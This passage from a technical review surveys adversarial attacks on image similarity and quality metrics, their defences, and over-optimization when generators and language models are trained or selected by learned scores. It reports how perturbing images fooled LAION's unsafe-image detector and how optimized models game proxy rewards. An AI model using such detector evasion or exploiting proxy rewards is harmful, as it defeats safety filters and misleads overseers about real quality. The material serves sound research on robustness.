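| Pixel distance | 77% | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 77% | 4% | 26% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 85% | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 89% | 6% | 33% |
| PIM-5 | 90% | 31% | 39% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS, AlexNet | 91% | 4% | 13% |

PIM-5 learned from neighbouring video frames, without human judgments. It tolerates small shifts of a whole image well, but evidently not warps, which move parts of the image differently.

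Resisting an attack designed against another metric is weak evidence that a metric is robust. Such attacks reversed at most 11% of WaDIQaM-FR's correct verdicts in this test, but the direct multi-step attack had reversed all but 15 of 10,191. They reversed at most 13% for Shift-tolerant LPIPS, a modified version of LPIPS, but a direct attack on another set of small patches reversed 82%.

### DreamSim under attack

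Metrics for whole images are at least as fragile. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, which combines three fine-tuned backbones, by changing only the reference image in the NIGHTS triplets. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each value by a third of one brightness level.

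| Metric | No attack | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| CLIP part alone | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP part alone | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO part alone | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |

DreamSim does worse than chance even at the smallest attack size. Combining three backbones made it the most accurate metric in the table, but two of those backbones withstand small attacks better on their own.

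The models had this weakness both with and without fine-tuning on human judgments. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) let an attacker change each pixel value of the reference image by up to 4 brightness levels. Frozen DINO's score fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and the score of DINO fine-tuned with LoRA fell from 94.5% to 3.6%. A CLIP model with a convolutional network fell to 0.0% whether frozen or fine-tuned.

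### Attacks on scores for a single image

A no-reference quality model rates one image without an original to compare it with. Attacks on such a model need a careful test of visibility, because a change that people can see may really make the image worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, therefore used human viewers. (This is a different Zhang from the one who introduced LPIPS.)

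The researchers attacked four models. BRISQUE uses hand-designed image statistics, CORNIA uses a codebook of typical patches, and Ma19 and UNIQUE are neural networks trained to judge quality. None of them is a small readout of a frozen pretrained network. For each of 12 photographs, the researchers made 32 altered versions per setting, with changes ranging from faint to strong. Fifteen people saw the original and an altered version for one second each and said whether they looked different. A version passed if people failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time, and the researchers kept the passing version that moved the score most.

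They then correlated each model's scores with human ratings over the 12 originals and the 12 altered copies, giving each copy its original's rating. Before the attack, the Spearman correlations were above 0.9 for BRISQUE, CORNIA and UNIQUE. Afterwards, no model's correlation exceeded 0.25, and UNIQUE's were negative. The hand-designed model failed about as badly as the networks. The drop is too large to be a sampling accident, even with only 12 photographs.

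Nearly all the pixel changes that passed the viewers' test were smaller than 4 brightness levels. In one example with a limit of 8, the attack on BRISQUE left visible noise around objects. Other studies that allow 8 levels may therefore include visible changes. This matters less when people judge pose or layout, as in NIGHTS, because faint noise doesn't affect those judgments.

An attacker can do similar damage without access to a model's internals. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024) could only submit images and read the scores. They tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each image and kept each change that lowered the score of a good image or raised the score of a bad one. No pixel value moved by more than 3 levels. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings before and after the attack, on 50 test images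 from each of three databases. All four models' networks had been trained on quality ratings, so this experiment doesn't test frozen backbones either.

| Model | LIVE | CSIQ | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.96 → 0.32 | 0.89 → −0.07 | 0.86 → 0.33 |
| UNIQUE | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.77 → −0.31 | 0.80 → −0.41 |
| TReS | 0.97 → 0.14 | 0.91 → −0.28 | 0.93 → −0.23 |
| LIQE | 0.97 → 0.39 | 0.87 → 0.26 | 0.80 → 0.21 |

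When Ran and colleagues limited the changes to 1 level, the correlations on LIVE stayed between 0.85 and 0.93. Images made to fool one model also had little effect on the others. On LIVE, for example, TReS kept its correlation of 0.97 on images that fooled DBCNN. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks transferred poorly, with correlations above 0.8 in 43 of 48 cases. Keeping a quality model's weights secret therefore protects it from attacks made against other models, but not from an attacker who can query it thousands of times.

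Secrecy helps even less when a small head sits on a public backbone, because the attacker already has most of the scorer. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this on LAION's detector for sexual images, a small multilayer head on a frozen CLIP model. It has the same design as the LAION aesthetic predictor but judges content instead of beauty. The detector originally flagged 99.6% of unsafe images. Using only the public CLIP model, the researchers then changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels to move the images' embeddings towards those of harmless pictures. This reduced the detection rate to 28.2%. When they used the head as well, the detector flagged none of the images.

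### Defences and their costs

One defence is to average a metric's output over many randomly transformed copies of the images, so that a misleading change has to keep working when the image moves or changes size. Kettunen and colleagues built E-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS that does this, and Ghildyal and Liu included it in their transfer test. Before the attack it matched human judgments on 90% of the triplets, about as often as other versions of LPIPS, so averaging loses little accuracy. Its main drawback is computing time, since every comparison requires many runs of the network. E-LPIPS did worse than ordinary LPIPS with VGG against warping, which reversed 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS. It did only somewhat better against the stronger attack, which reversed 33%, compared with 43%.

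Another defence is adversarial training, which trains the scorer to judge correctly on images altered to fool it. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applied it only to the linear weights of LPIPS and kept the AlexNet backbone frozen. Averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, accuracy without an attack fell from 69.8% to 69.2%. Under an attack of up to 8 levels on one of the distorted patches, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 62.4%.

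That attack was probably weak. Ghildyal and Liu's multi-step attack reversed 78% of LPIPS's correct predictions on unanimous triplets with a limit half as large, so a strong attack should have pushed accuracy far below 50%. When Croce and colleagues retested R-LPIPS with changes of up to 4 levels, its accuracy on BAPPS was only 7.0%. They changed the reference instead of a distorted patch, and they enlarged the patches first, which gave the attack more pixels to change.

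The R-LPIPS study also reports much smaller distances between attacked photographs and their originals under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS. This is poor evidence of robustness, because scaling down the weights would also shrink the distances.

A provable bound removes the worry about weak attacks. LipSim uses a network f built from layers that can't amplify a change, so a change δ to an image moves its embedding by at most ‖δ‖. The embeddings have length one, and the distance between two images is one minus the inner product of their embeddings. For a reference x and two candidates x₀ and x₁, the gap between the distances is

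m = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = f(x)·(f(x₁) − f(x₀)).

Changing x by δ can change m by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The verdict therefore can't reverse as long as

‖δ‖ < |m| / ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖.

For example, if the gap is 0.06 and the candidates' embeddings are 0.3 apart, an attacker must change the reference by at least 0.2 to reverse the verdict.

CLIP and DINO don't satisfy this condition, so Ghazanfari and colleagues had to train a new backbone. They first trained it to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS with a loss that rewards a wide gap between the two distances. Requiring a wider gap strengthens the guarantee but lowers ordinary accuracy.

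| Gap demanded in training | Ordinary accuracy | Provably correct, size 0.14 | Provably correct, size 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 23.5% |

DreamSim's ordinary accuracy is 96.2%, so the guarantee comes with a drop of more than 10 points. It also covers only very small changes. A change of size 0.42, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, moves each value by less than a third of a brightness level, and an attacker can make much larger changes without people noticing.

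LipSim's accuracy under tested attacks is higher than its guaranteed minimum. In the original study, it kept 61.8% accuracy under an attack of size 3, compared with 0.9% for DreamSim. Croce and colleagues later attacked three released versions of LipSim, and the most robust kept 53.1% accuracy at that size.

### Robust backbones

Croce and colleagues changed the backbone before any human judgments came in. They fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs in two ways. The first, called FARE, keeps the embedding of an attacked photograph close to the original model's embedding of the unaltered one. It adjusts the new backbone φ to make

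max over small δ of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

as small as possible. The second, TeCoA, trains the backbone to match attacked photographs with the names of the objects they show. Neither uses judgments of similarity.

They then used each backbone as a similarity metric in three ways: comparing its frozen embeddings directly, training a small multilayer head on those embeddings, or fine-tuning the backbone with LoRA on unattacked NIGHTS triplets. Each cell shows accuracy on NIGHTS without an attack and under an attack of up to 4 levels, for a CLIP model with a convolutional network.

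| Method | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no head | 87.2% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 74.3% | 92.3% → 81.9% |
| Frozen, small multilayer head | 90.2% → 0.0% | 92.5% → 78.2% | 94.5% → 84.4% |
| LoRA | 95.4% → 0.0% | 95.3% → 85.6% | 95.0% → 87.2% |

Most of the weakness is in the backbone. Ordinary CLIP falls to zero even without a head, so a trained head can't be the cause. With a robust backbone, a head trained without attacked images keeps 84.4%. The researchers also checked that their attack wasn't too weak. Running it for ten times as many steps barely changed the results for the FARE backbone, and a different, gradient-free attack produced no further errors.

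A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Starting from a grey picture, Croce and colleagues searched for an image whose embedding matched that of a given photograph. For ordinary CLIP, the resulting images looked like noise, but their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of the photographs. A head receives almost the same vector in both cases, so it would need to be extremely sensitive to score the two images differently. For the robust backbones, the same search produced recognizable versions of the photographs.

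The readout still has some influence. DISTS reads a modified VGG network, and the multi-step attack reversed only 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 88% for LPIPS with VGG. DISTS has a different readout, which compares overall statistics of the features instead of matching them position by position, but it also changes the backbone by smoothing the pooling layers. R-LPIPS doesn't show how much an adversarially trained head could achieve in general, because it adjusted only about a thousand weights on an old classifier. A larger head on a frozen modern backbone might find more stable features.

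Adversarial training did not lower the frozen backbones' ordinary accuracy on NIGHTS, and without a head it raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. Accuracy did fall on other tasks. With FARE, CLIP's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects fell from 71.8% to 62.6%, and its average over 13 other classification datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet, at 67.1%, but worse on the other datasets, at 56.2%. A developer who uses one set of stored embeddings for many purposes would have to replace them all and accept these losses.

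Robust backbones also solve only part of the problem on BAPPS. They raised ordinary accuracy from 68.2% to about 74%, but none of the CLIP or DINO versions' accuracy stayed above about 30% under attack. Two distorted copies of one patch often differ only slightly, so moving the embedding slightly is probably enough to reverse their order.

Croce and colleagues combined LAION's unsafe-image detector with one that compares images by their FARE embeddings, and flagged an image if either detector did. The combination flagged at least 91.0% of attacked unsafe images, but its accuracy on unaltered safe images was 89.6%, compared with 98.2% for LAION's detector alone.

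### Images on which two metrics disagree most

An older method compares two metrics without requiring an invisible change. Wang and Simoncelli introduced it in 2008 as maximum differentiation competition, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a close relative of their attack. Starting from an image x₀, a computer searches for two images x and y that

maximize f₁(x) − f₁(y), subject to f₂(x) = f₂(y) = f₂(x₀),

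where f₁ and f₂ are the two quality scores. According to f₁, one image is much better than the other, while according to f₂ they are equally good. People then look at the pair. If they clearly prefer x, f₂ has missed a difference that matters, and if they see no difference in quality, f₁ has exaggerated one. If they prefer y, both scores are wrong. Swapping the roles of f₁ and f₂ gives a second pair that tests the metrics the other way round.

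For two linear probes on the same frozen representation, we can calculate by hand a direction that changes one score but not the other. Suppose the probes have weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). If two images' representations differ by (2, −1), their scores differ by 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 on the first probe and 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 on the second. Among differences of the same length that leave the second score unchanged, this one changes the first score the most. We can learn more about which probe is better from a few human judgments of such pairs than from many judgments of ordinary pairs on which the probes agree.

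An adversarial attack moves one model's score while keeping the image the same to human eyes, so it tests that model alone. The competition instead holds another model's score constant, and the two images may look very different. It therefore finds large, visible mistakes that an attack limited to a few brightness levels can't reach, but it needs new human judgments for every pair of models.

A related method, eigen-distortion analysis, tests a representation without comparing it to another one. It computes the directions in which a pixel change of fixed size moves the representation most and least. These are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, where J is again the matrix of the representation's derivatives with respect to the pixels. Researchers then measure how strong each change must be before people notice it. If the representation resembles human vision,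 people should notice the change that moves it most at a much lower strength than the change that moves it least.

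## Optimization experiments: image generators trained to raise a score

Training an image generator to raise a score tests the score differently than an adversarial attack does. The training changes every image the generator makes, often visibly, so people can judge the results.

### Quality metrics as training targets

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. For each task, they trained eleven copies of one network, each to make its output as close as possible to the original picture according to a different metric. One metric was the mean absolute error of the pixel values (MAE), and every copy started from a network already trained on MAE. Twenty-five people then compared the outputs for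 20 photographs two at a time, with the original beside them.

In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the other ten networks did. The training therefore worked as intended, so ugly pictures are evidence against the metric.

People liked the pictures trained on LPIPS and DISTS best in three of the four tasks. Both metrics read VGG features, and LPIPS used its version with learned linear weights. The exception was noise removal, where MAE and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, did best. MS-SSIM was not significantly better than MAE on any task. (Ding and colleagues also designed DISTS, but the raters didn't know the purpose of the study.)

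Agreement with people on a standard benchmark would not have predicted this. For each metric, the table shows the correlation with human scores on TID2013 and the agreement with people's choices between the optimized pictures, averaged over the four tasks.

| Metric | TID2013, Spearman | Agreement on optimized pictures | Typical fault when used as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 51% | False ripples near edges |
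| FSIM | 0.851 | 53% | False ripples near edges |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 73% | Leftover noise |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 48% | False ripples, dark pictures |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 63% | Blur |
| NLPD | 0.808 | 60% | Blur |
| MAD | 0.740 | 66% | White dots |
| CW-SSIM | 0.725 | 59% | Blur, repeating patterns |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 76% | Leftover noise |
| VIF | 0.654 | 60% | Exaggerated contrast |

Across these ten metrics, the two columns have a Spearman correlation of −0.43. VSI scores highest on TID2013 but is close to chance on the optimized pictures. VSI, FSIM and GMSD depend heavily on the strength of edges, and a network can score well on them by producing ripples with the right edge statistics. TID2013 doesn't expose this weakness because its distortions were not made to exploit any metric.

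Agreement with people on the outputs of real algorithms was a better guide to which metrics make good training targets. Either LPIPS or DISTS agreed with people most often on each of the four kinds of algorithm in the BAPPS test sets. But even good agreement on optimized pictures doesn't guarantee that a metric is a good target. PieAPP, a neural metric that Ding and colleagues did not use for training, agreed with people on 73% of the choices, about as often as DISTS. However, none of those pictures came from a network trained to optimize PieAPP.

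In an earlier test in the same study, Ding and colleagues started from noise or a compressed copy of a picture and adjusted the pixels directly to minimize the distance from the original under each of 17 metrics. The distance always fell substantially, but with many metrics the resulting picture looked worse than the starting point. Ding and colleagues count PieAPP among these metrics, which discard so much information that very different pictures can have almost the same representation. Optimizing with MS-SSIM, NLPD or DISTS recovered the original, because under these metrics no other picture has a distance of zero from it.

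Training toward a reference picture therefore has a safe target, provided the metric keeps enough information to distinguish the reference from other pictures. A beauty score has no reference, so the highest-scoring picture may be one that nobody wanted.

### Training on the LAION score

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over about 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. In 2023, two research teams trained it to raise the LAION aesthetic score of its images, which comes from a linear head on a frozen CLIP model. They changed only the generator's weights.

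Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, generates images, scores them and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. In its simplest form, it changes the generator's weights in the direction

average of r(x₀) Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where c is the prompt, x_t is the partly denoised image at step t, and r(x₀) is the score of the finished image. In practice, DDPO first subtracts the prompt's average score, so a picture of a cat competes with other pictures of cats. The method needs only the value of the score, so it works even if the scorer's internals are secret, but it needs tens of thousands of scored images.

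*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which uses the score's gradient instead. DRaFT calculates how the score would change with each pixel and how each pixel would change with the generator's weights, then adjusts those weights through LoRA to raise the score. Following the gradient back through only the last denoising step worked better than going through all 50, apparently because gradients explode over many steps. The most efficient version raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

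Clark and colleagues also report that the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper came from faulty code. Black's team reran the experiment for them, and this time DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images.

Training at first made the pictures more attractive. DDPO turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings, and the score also rose for animals that were not in the training prompts. With more training, all the methods that Clark and colleagues compared produced very similar high-scoring images. Black and colleagues avoided showing such a collapse by visually selecting the last version of each generator before it deteriorated.

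The examples of over-optimization come from other targets. A generator trained to make images that compress badly produced noise. Another, trained to show a requested number of animals and scored by a vision-language model, learned to write the number in the picture. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

The LAION head scores the image without using the prompt, so the picture with the highest score is the best answer to every prompt, and nothing in the target rewards variety. The generator would therefore collapse even if the head modeled average taste perfectly. Errors in the head instead determine whether people would find that one picture beautiful.

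Clark and colleagues tried two ways to keep the images varied. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic scorer during training, but the images still collapsed. They also added a reward for differences between images, measured by pixel distance or LPIPS. A large reward for LPIPS distance made the images differ more, but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylized.

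### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty ties the generator to its starting point, which does depend on the prompt. If π₀(x|c) is the original generator's probability of producing image x for prompt c, the best generator under the penalty is

π(x|c) ∝ π₀(x|c) e^(r(x)/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the prompt is "squirrel" and the original generator is a million times as likely to produce a certain squirrel picture, which scores 6, as a certain landscape, which scores 8. The two-point advantage multiplies the landscape's relative odds by e^(2/β). With β = 0.2 that is about 22,000, so the squirrel remains 45 times as likely. With β = 0.1 it is about 485 million, and the landscape becomes 485 times as likely. A moderate change in β can therefore decide whether the generator follows the prompt.

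Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) based a training method, *PRDP*, on this formula. For two images a and b with the same prompt, the formula implies that training should multiply the odds of a relative to b by e^((r_a − r_b)/β). PRDP trains the generator to match this value, which turns reinforcement learning into ordinary regression.

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion was trained to raise its LAION aesthetic score, with 45 animal names as prompts and 512 images scored in each of 250 rounds. With DDPO, which has no KL penalty, the generator ended up producing similar images regardless of the prompt. The same happened with PRDP when β, the weight of its KL penalty, was 0.1, and the scores rose even higher. As β increased, the images matched their prompts better according to HPSv2 and PickScore, two scorers that take both the prompt and the image as input. With β = 10, the aesthetic score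 still rose significantly above the original generator's, and the images matched their prompts no worse than before.

These values of β can't be compared directly with β in the formula, because the published code averages the change in log probability over the 50 denoising steps instead of adding it up. A setting of 10 in the code corresponds to 0.2 in the formula.

The penalty doesn't make the score any more accurate, but it keeps the generator closer to the kinds of picture that people have rated.

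### What a higher score costs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, measured how much prompt match and variety images lose when different methods raise their LAION score. (This is a different Lee from the one who compared training on ratings with training on their differences.) Their method, DAV, alternates between searching and training. During the search, the generator produces several candidates at each denoising step and favours those likely to lead to a high score. It then learns to reproduce what the search found. Training on a varied set makes the generator less likely to stop producing any kind of picture in the set, whereas methods like DDPO can end up producing only one kind.

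The table shows averages over three training runs with 40 animal prompts. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between generated images. ImageReward was trained on human preferences and uses the prompt when scoring an image. DAS, developed by another team, searches for high-scoring images without changing the generator's weights.

| Method | LAION score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
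| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, search only | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV followed by search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last version saved before over-optimization, but these generators had already lost more than a quarter of their diversity. Their ImageReward values are less certain because they varied between runs, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.64.

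DAS matched DRaFT's score without losing any diversity, so whether diversity falls at a LAION score of 7.22 depends on how the method reaches that score. As expected, the KL penalty lowered DAV's aesthetic score by about a point and increased its variety and ImageReward.

It is much less clear that the pictures became more beautiful. A score of 9.18 is far above the usual 6.5 threshold for a high-quality image. The head learned from few, if any, pictures near that level, so its scores there are extrapolations. Lee and colleagues checked the scores with other automatic scorers but did not ask people to rate the images.

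### When the scorer was fine-tuned

HPSv2 and PickScore are useful to compare with the LAION score because developers have trained generators on all three with the same methods. Both are versions of OpenCLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images generated for the same prompt. They compare the image's embedding with the prompt's, so an image that doesn't match the prompt should score lower.

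Training on these two scorers caused less drastic failures than training on the LAION score did. Clark and colleagues found that HPSv2 favoured colourful pictures that looked less like photographs. When they optimized the generator too far for either score, its images became less diverse and less realistic. Training on a weighted mixture of all three scores sometimes made images match the prompt better. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the original generator produced a faithful picture less than half the time, and the trained generator almost always did. But the trained generator also produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

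Much of a generator's gain on the scorer it was trained on may be specific to that scorer. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on HPSv2 and another on PickScore, then measured both with HPSv2. The average score rose from 0.270 to 0.354 with HPSv2 training but only to 0.287 with PickScore training, about a fifth of the gain. These results don't show how much either generator improved in people's judgment, since the two scorers may reward different real qualities. The scorers may also share errors, because they have the same backbone.

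To reduce over-optimization, Clark and colleagues tried stopping training early, adding a KL penalty, and multiplying the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. They trained the generator to raise its HPSv2 score and checked the results with PickScore. Scaling the LoRA weights worked best, and developers can adjust the scaling after training.

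Deng and colleagues' settings also suggest that the LAION score needs more restraint. They reported clear improvements on HPSv2 and PickScore with a β of 0.00003. A β of 0.1, more than 3,000 times as large, failed on the LAION score. Differences in scale explain only part of this, since HPSv2 rose by about 0.06 in their experiment, while the LAION score typically rises by one to three points. However, training on the LAION score also lasted two and a half times as long.

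These results don't establish that frozen heads are worse targets than fine-tuned scorers, because none of the studies compares the two with the same backbone, labels and inputs. The LAION head ignores prompts because it receives only the image, and a fine-tuned scorer given only the image would ignore them too. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to raise the similarity between image and prompt as measured by plain CLIP, which had not been fine-tuned on preferences. The similarity rose, but image quality fell after many steps. Giving the scorer access to the prompt therefore keeps it from ignoring the prompt, whether or not it was fine-tuned, but doesn't protect image quality.

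### Human ratings of the optimized images

The clearest evidence from human ratings comes from a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, and a fine-tuned scorer, HPSv2.1. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX in several ways. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last three columns show the percentage of ratings that were "excellent". GenEval is an automatic test of how well images match their prompts.

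| Generator | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

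ReFL is an older gradient method similar to DRaFT, and DanceGRPO uses reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues developed Direct-Align and SRPO. The four methods in the middle of the table all raised HPSv2.1, but none raised the share of images that people rated excellent overall. DRaFT's small decline could be chance, but ReFL's decline in all three human ratings is harder to attribute to chance. So fine-tuning a scorer on preferences doesn't prevent over-optimization, even when the scorer reads the prompt.

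ImageReward scores also rose for all four methods, although no generator had been trained on ImageReward. Checking an optimized generator with a second scorer can therefore miss a decline that people notice. This weakens the evidence from Lee and colleagues' table, where ImageReward is the main sign that DAV's pictures remained good. Shared biases may be part of the problem. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas. Earlier work found that such scorers also tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail.

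SRPO is the main evidence on the other side, because it trained on the same scorer and people strongly preferred the result. It uses the difference between two scores of the same image instead of a single score. One score comes from the prompt with a desired word such as "realistic" added, and the other from the prompt with an unwanted description. Since HPSv2.1 compares the image's embedding f(x) with a text embedding, the difference is proportional to

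f(x)·C₁ − f(x)·C₂ = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the two text embeddings.

For example, suppose one entry of f(x) measures redness and another measures realism. If C₁ = (1, 0.8) and C₂ = (1, 0.2), the difference is (0, 0.6), so the preference for red cancels and only realism affects the score. For a given prompt, the score is a linear readout of the image embedding whose weights come from text, with no trained head. The backbone had already been fine-tuned on preferences, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary frozen CLIP model would work as well.

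SRPO left the ordinary HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, so a developer watching that score would have seen no progress. Direct-Align, the same approach without the paired prompts, did not improve the human ratings, which suggests that the paired prompts produced most of the gain. SRPO had an advantage in the comparison because it aimed at realism, which the annotators rated, while the other methods aimed at general preference. The result is therefore strong evidence that optimizing along a well-chosen direction can produce changes people value, but weaker evidence that SRPO is a better way to optimize any given score.

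## Optimization experiments: choosing and training language-model outputs by a score

Optimizing for a score can make a language model's answers worse, much as it does with generated images, but the damage is often easier to measure. A program can check the answers to many questions, so researchers can track real quality as the score rises without asking people at every step.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), one of the earliest experiments, still relied on human judges. It generated up to 2,048 summaries of each text and kept the one that scored highest, using either learned reward models or ROUGE, a formula that counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. The judges rated the summaries picked by ROUGE much lower than those picked by the reward models, and the quality of ROUGE's picks also declined much sooner as the number of candidates grew.

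Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this decline systematically in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized a language model to score well on the trained models. The trained models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. All of these reward models were fully fine-tuned, so the experiment is not direct evidence about small readouts of frozen networks.

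Researchers often measure how hard they have optimized by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-N selection it is approximately

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Training usually includes a KL penalty. In the form given in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), it subtracts β log(π(a|q)/π₀(a|q)) from the score of answer a to question q, where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Equal KL doesn't mean equal damage, however. In the summarization study, selection and training gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but training had moved the model further from its starting point.

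### A reward model trained on altered captions

Li and colleagues tested a much smaller scorer by using it to select answers. Their backbones are frozen versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. The head averages the activations of one middle layer over an answer's tokens, then computes a weighted sum of those averages. The smallest backbone has 2 billion weights, and its head has 2,048 weights.

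The training used no human preference labels. Each preferred answer is a caption that a person wrote for an image, and the rejected answer is usually an altered copy of that caption. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other alterations reorder the sentences or attach the end of another caption. A program can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

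An altered caption has the same author and most of the same style as the original. When Li and colleagues instead paired human captions with captions written by the model, the head scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It had apparently learned to recognize human writing, which didn't help it compare two model-written answers.

On the 32-billion-weight backbone, the head matched or beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks: 73.3% against 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, 72.4% against 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, and 59.9% against 59.7% on MMRB2. Only the lead on VL-RewardBench is too large to be chance. Multimodal RewardBench is also a weaker test because Li and colleagues used its labels to choose the layer. On MMRB2, the same frozen backbone did better when prompted to judge (64.6%), though this takes more computation.

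Changing the training pairs raised the score almost as much as fine-tuning the backbone did. With 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset, a head on the frozen 2-billion-weight backbone scored 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench, and fine-tuning the backbone raised this to 68.6%. Training the head on 15,000 altered captions instead, with the backbone still frozen, raised it to 68.2%, but the captions were longer, so this head learned from more than twice as much text.

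Length still caused problems. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, the head scored 99.8% with the 2-billion-weight backbone and 18.7% with the 8-billion-weight one. The smaller model's head tended to give shorter answers higher scores, while the larger model's head tended to give them lower scores. Most alterations leave a caption's length unchanged, so those pairs give no information about how the head should treat length. Each training step also compares captions of different images, and these comparisons can raise or lower the weight on length.

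### Equal benchmark scores, different choices

Two heads with similar benchmark scores can favour different answers. Li and colleagues used CLIP to measure how much each alteration reduced the match between caption and image. They then trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest reductions and a second on the quarter with the smallest. The first head scored 60.3% and the second 59.7% on Multimodal RewardBench, excluding its questions on safety and bias and its simple questions about images. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, which test whether a scorer prefers the answer without invented details, the first head scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%. The second head did better on the reasoning questions, with 63.4% against 56.8%, but that difference is less certain because there were only 317 of them.

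CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs, the alteration falls entirely after that cutoff. The two heads may therefore differ partly because one of them learned mainly from changes late in a caption.

To test how well the heads choose among answers, Li and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts. The table shows accuracy on 500 hard questions about photographs. The likelihood column shows the accuracy without a trained head, choosing the answer to which the unchanged 2-billion-weight model assigns the highest probability.

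| Model that answers | Single answer | Majority of 16 | Head on 2B backbone | Head on 8B backbone | Likelihood | Any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.4% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 71.4% | 94.0% |
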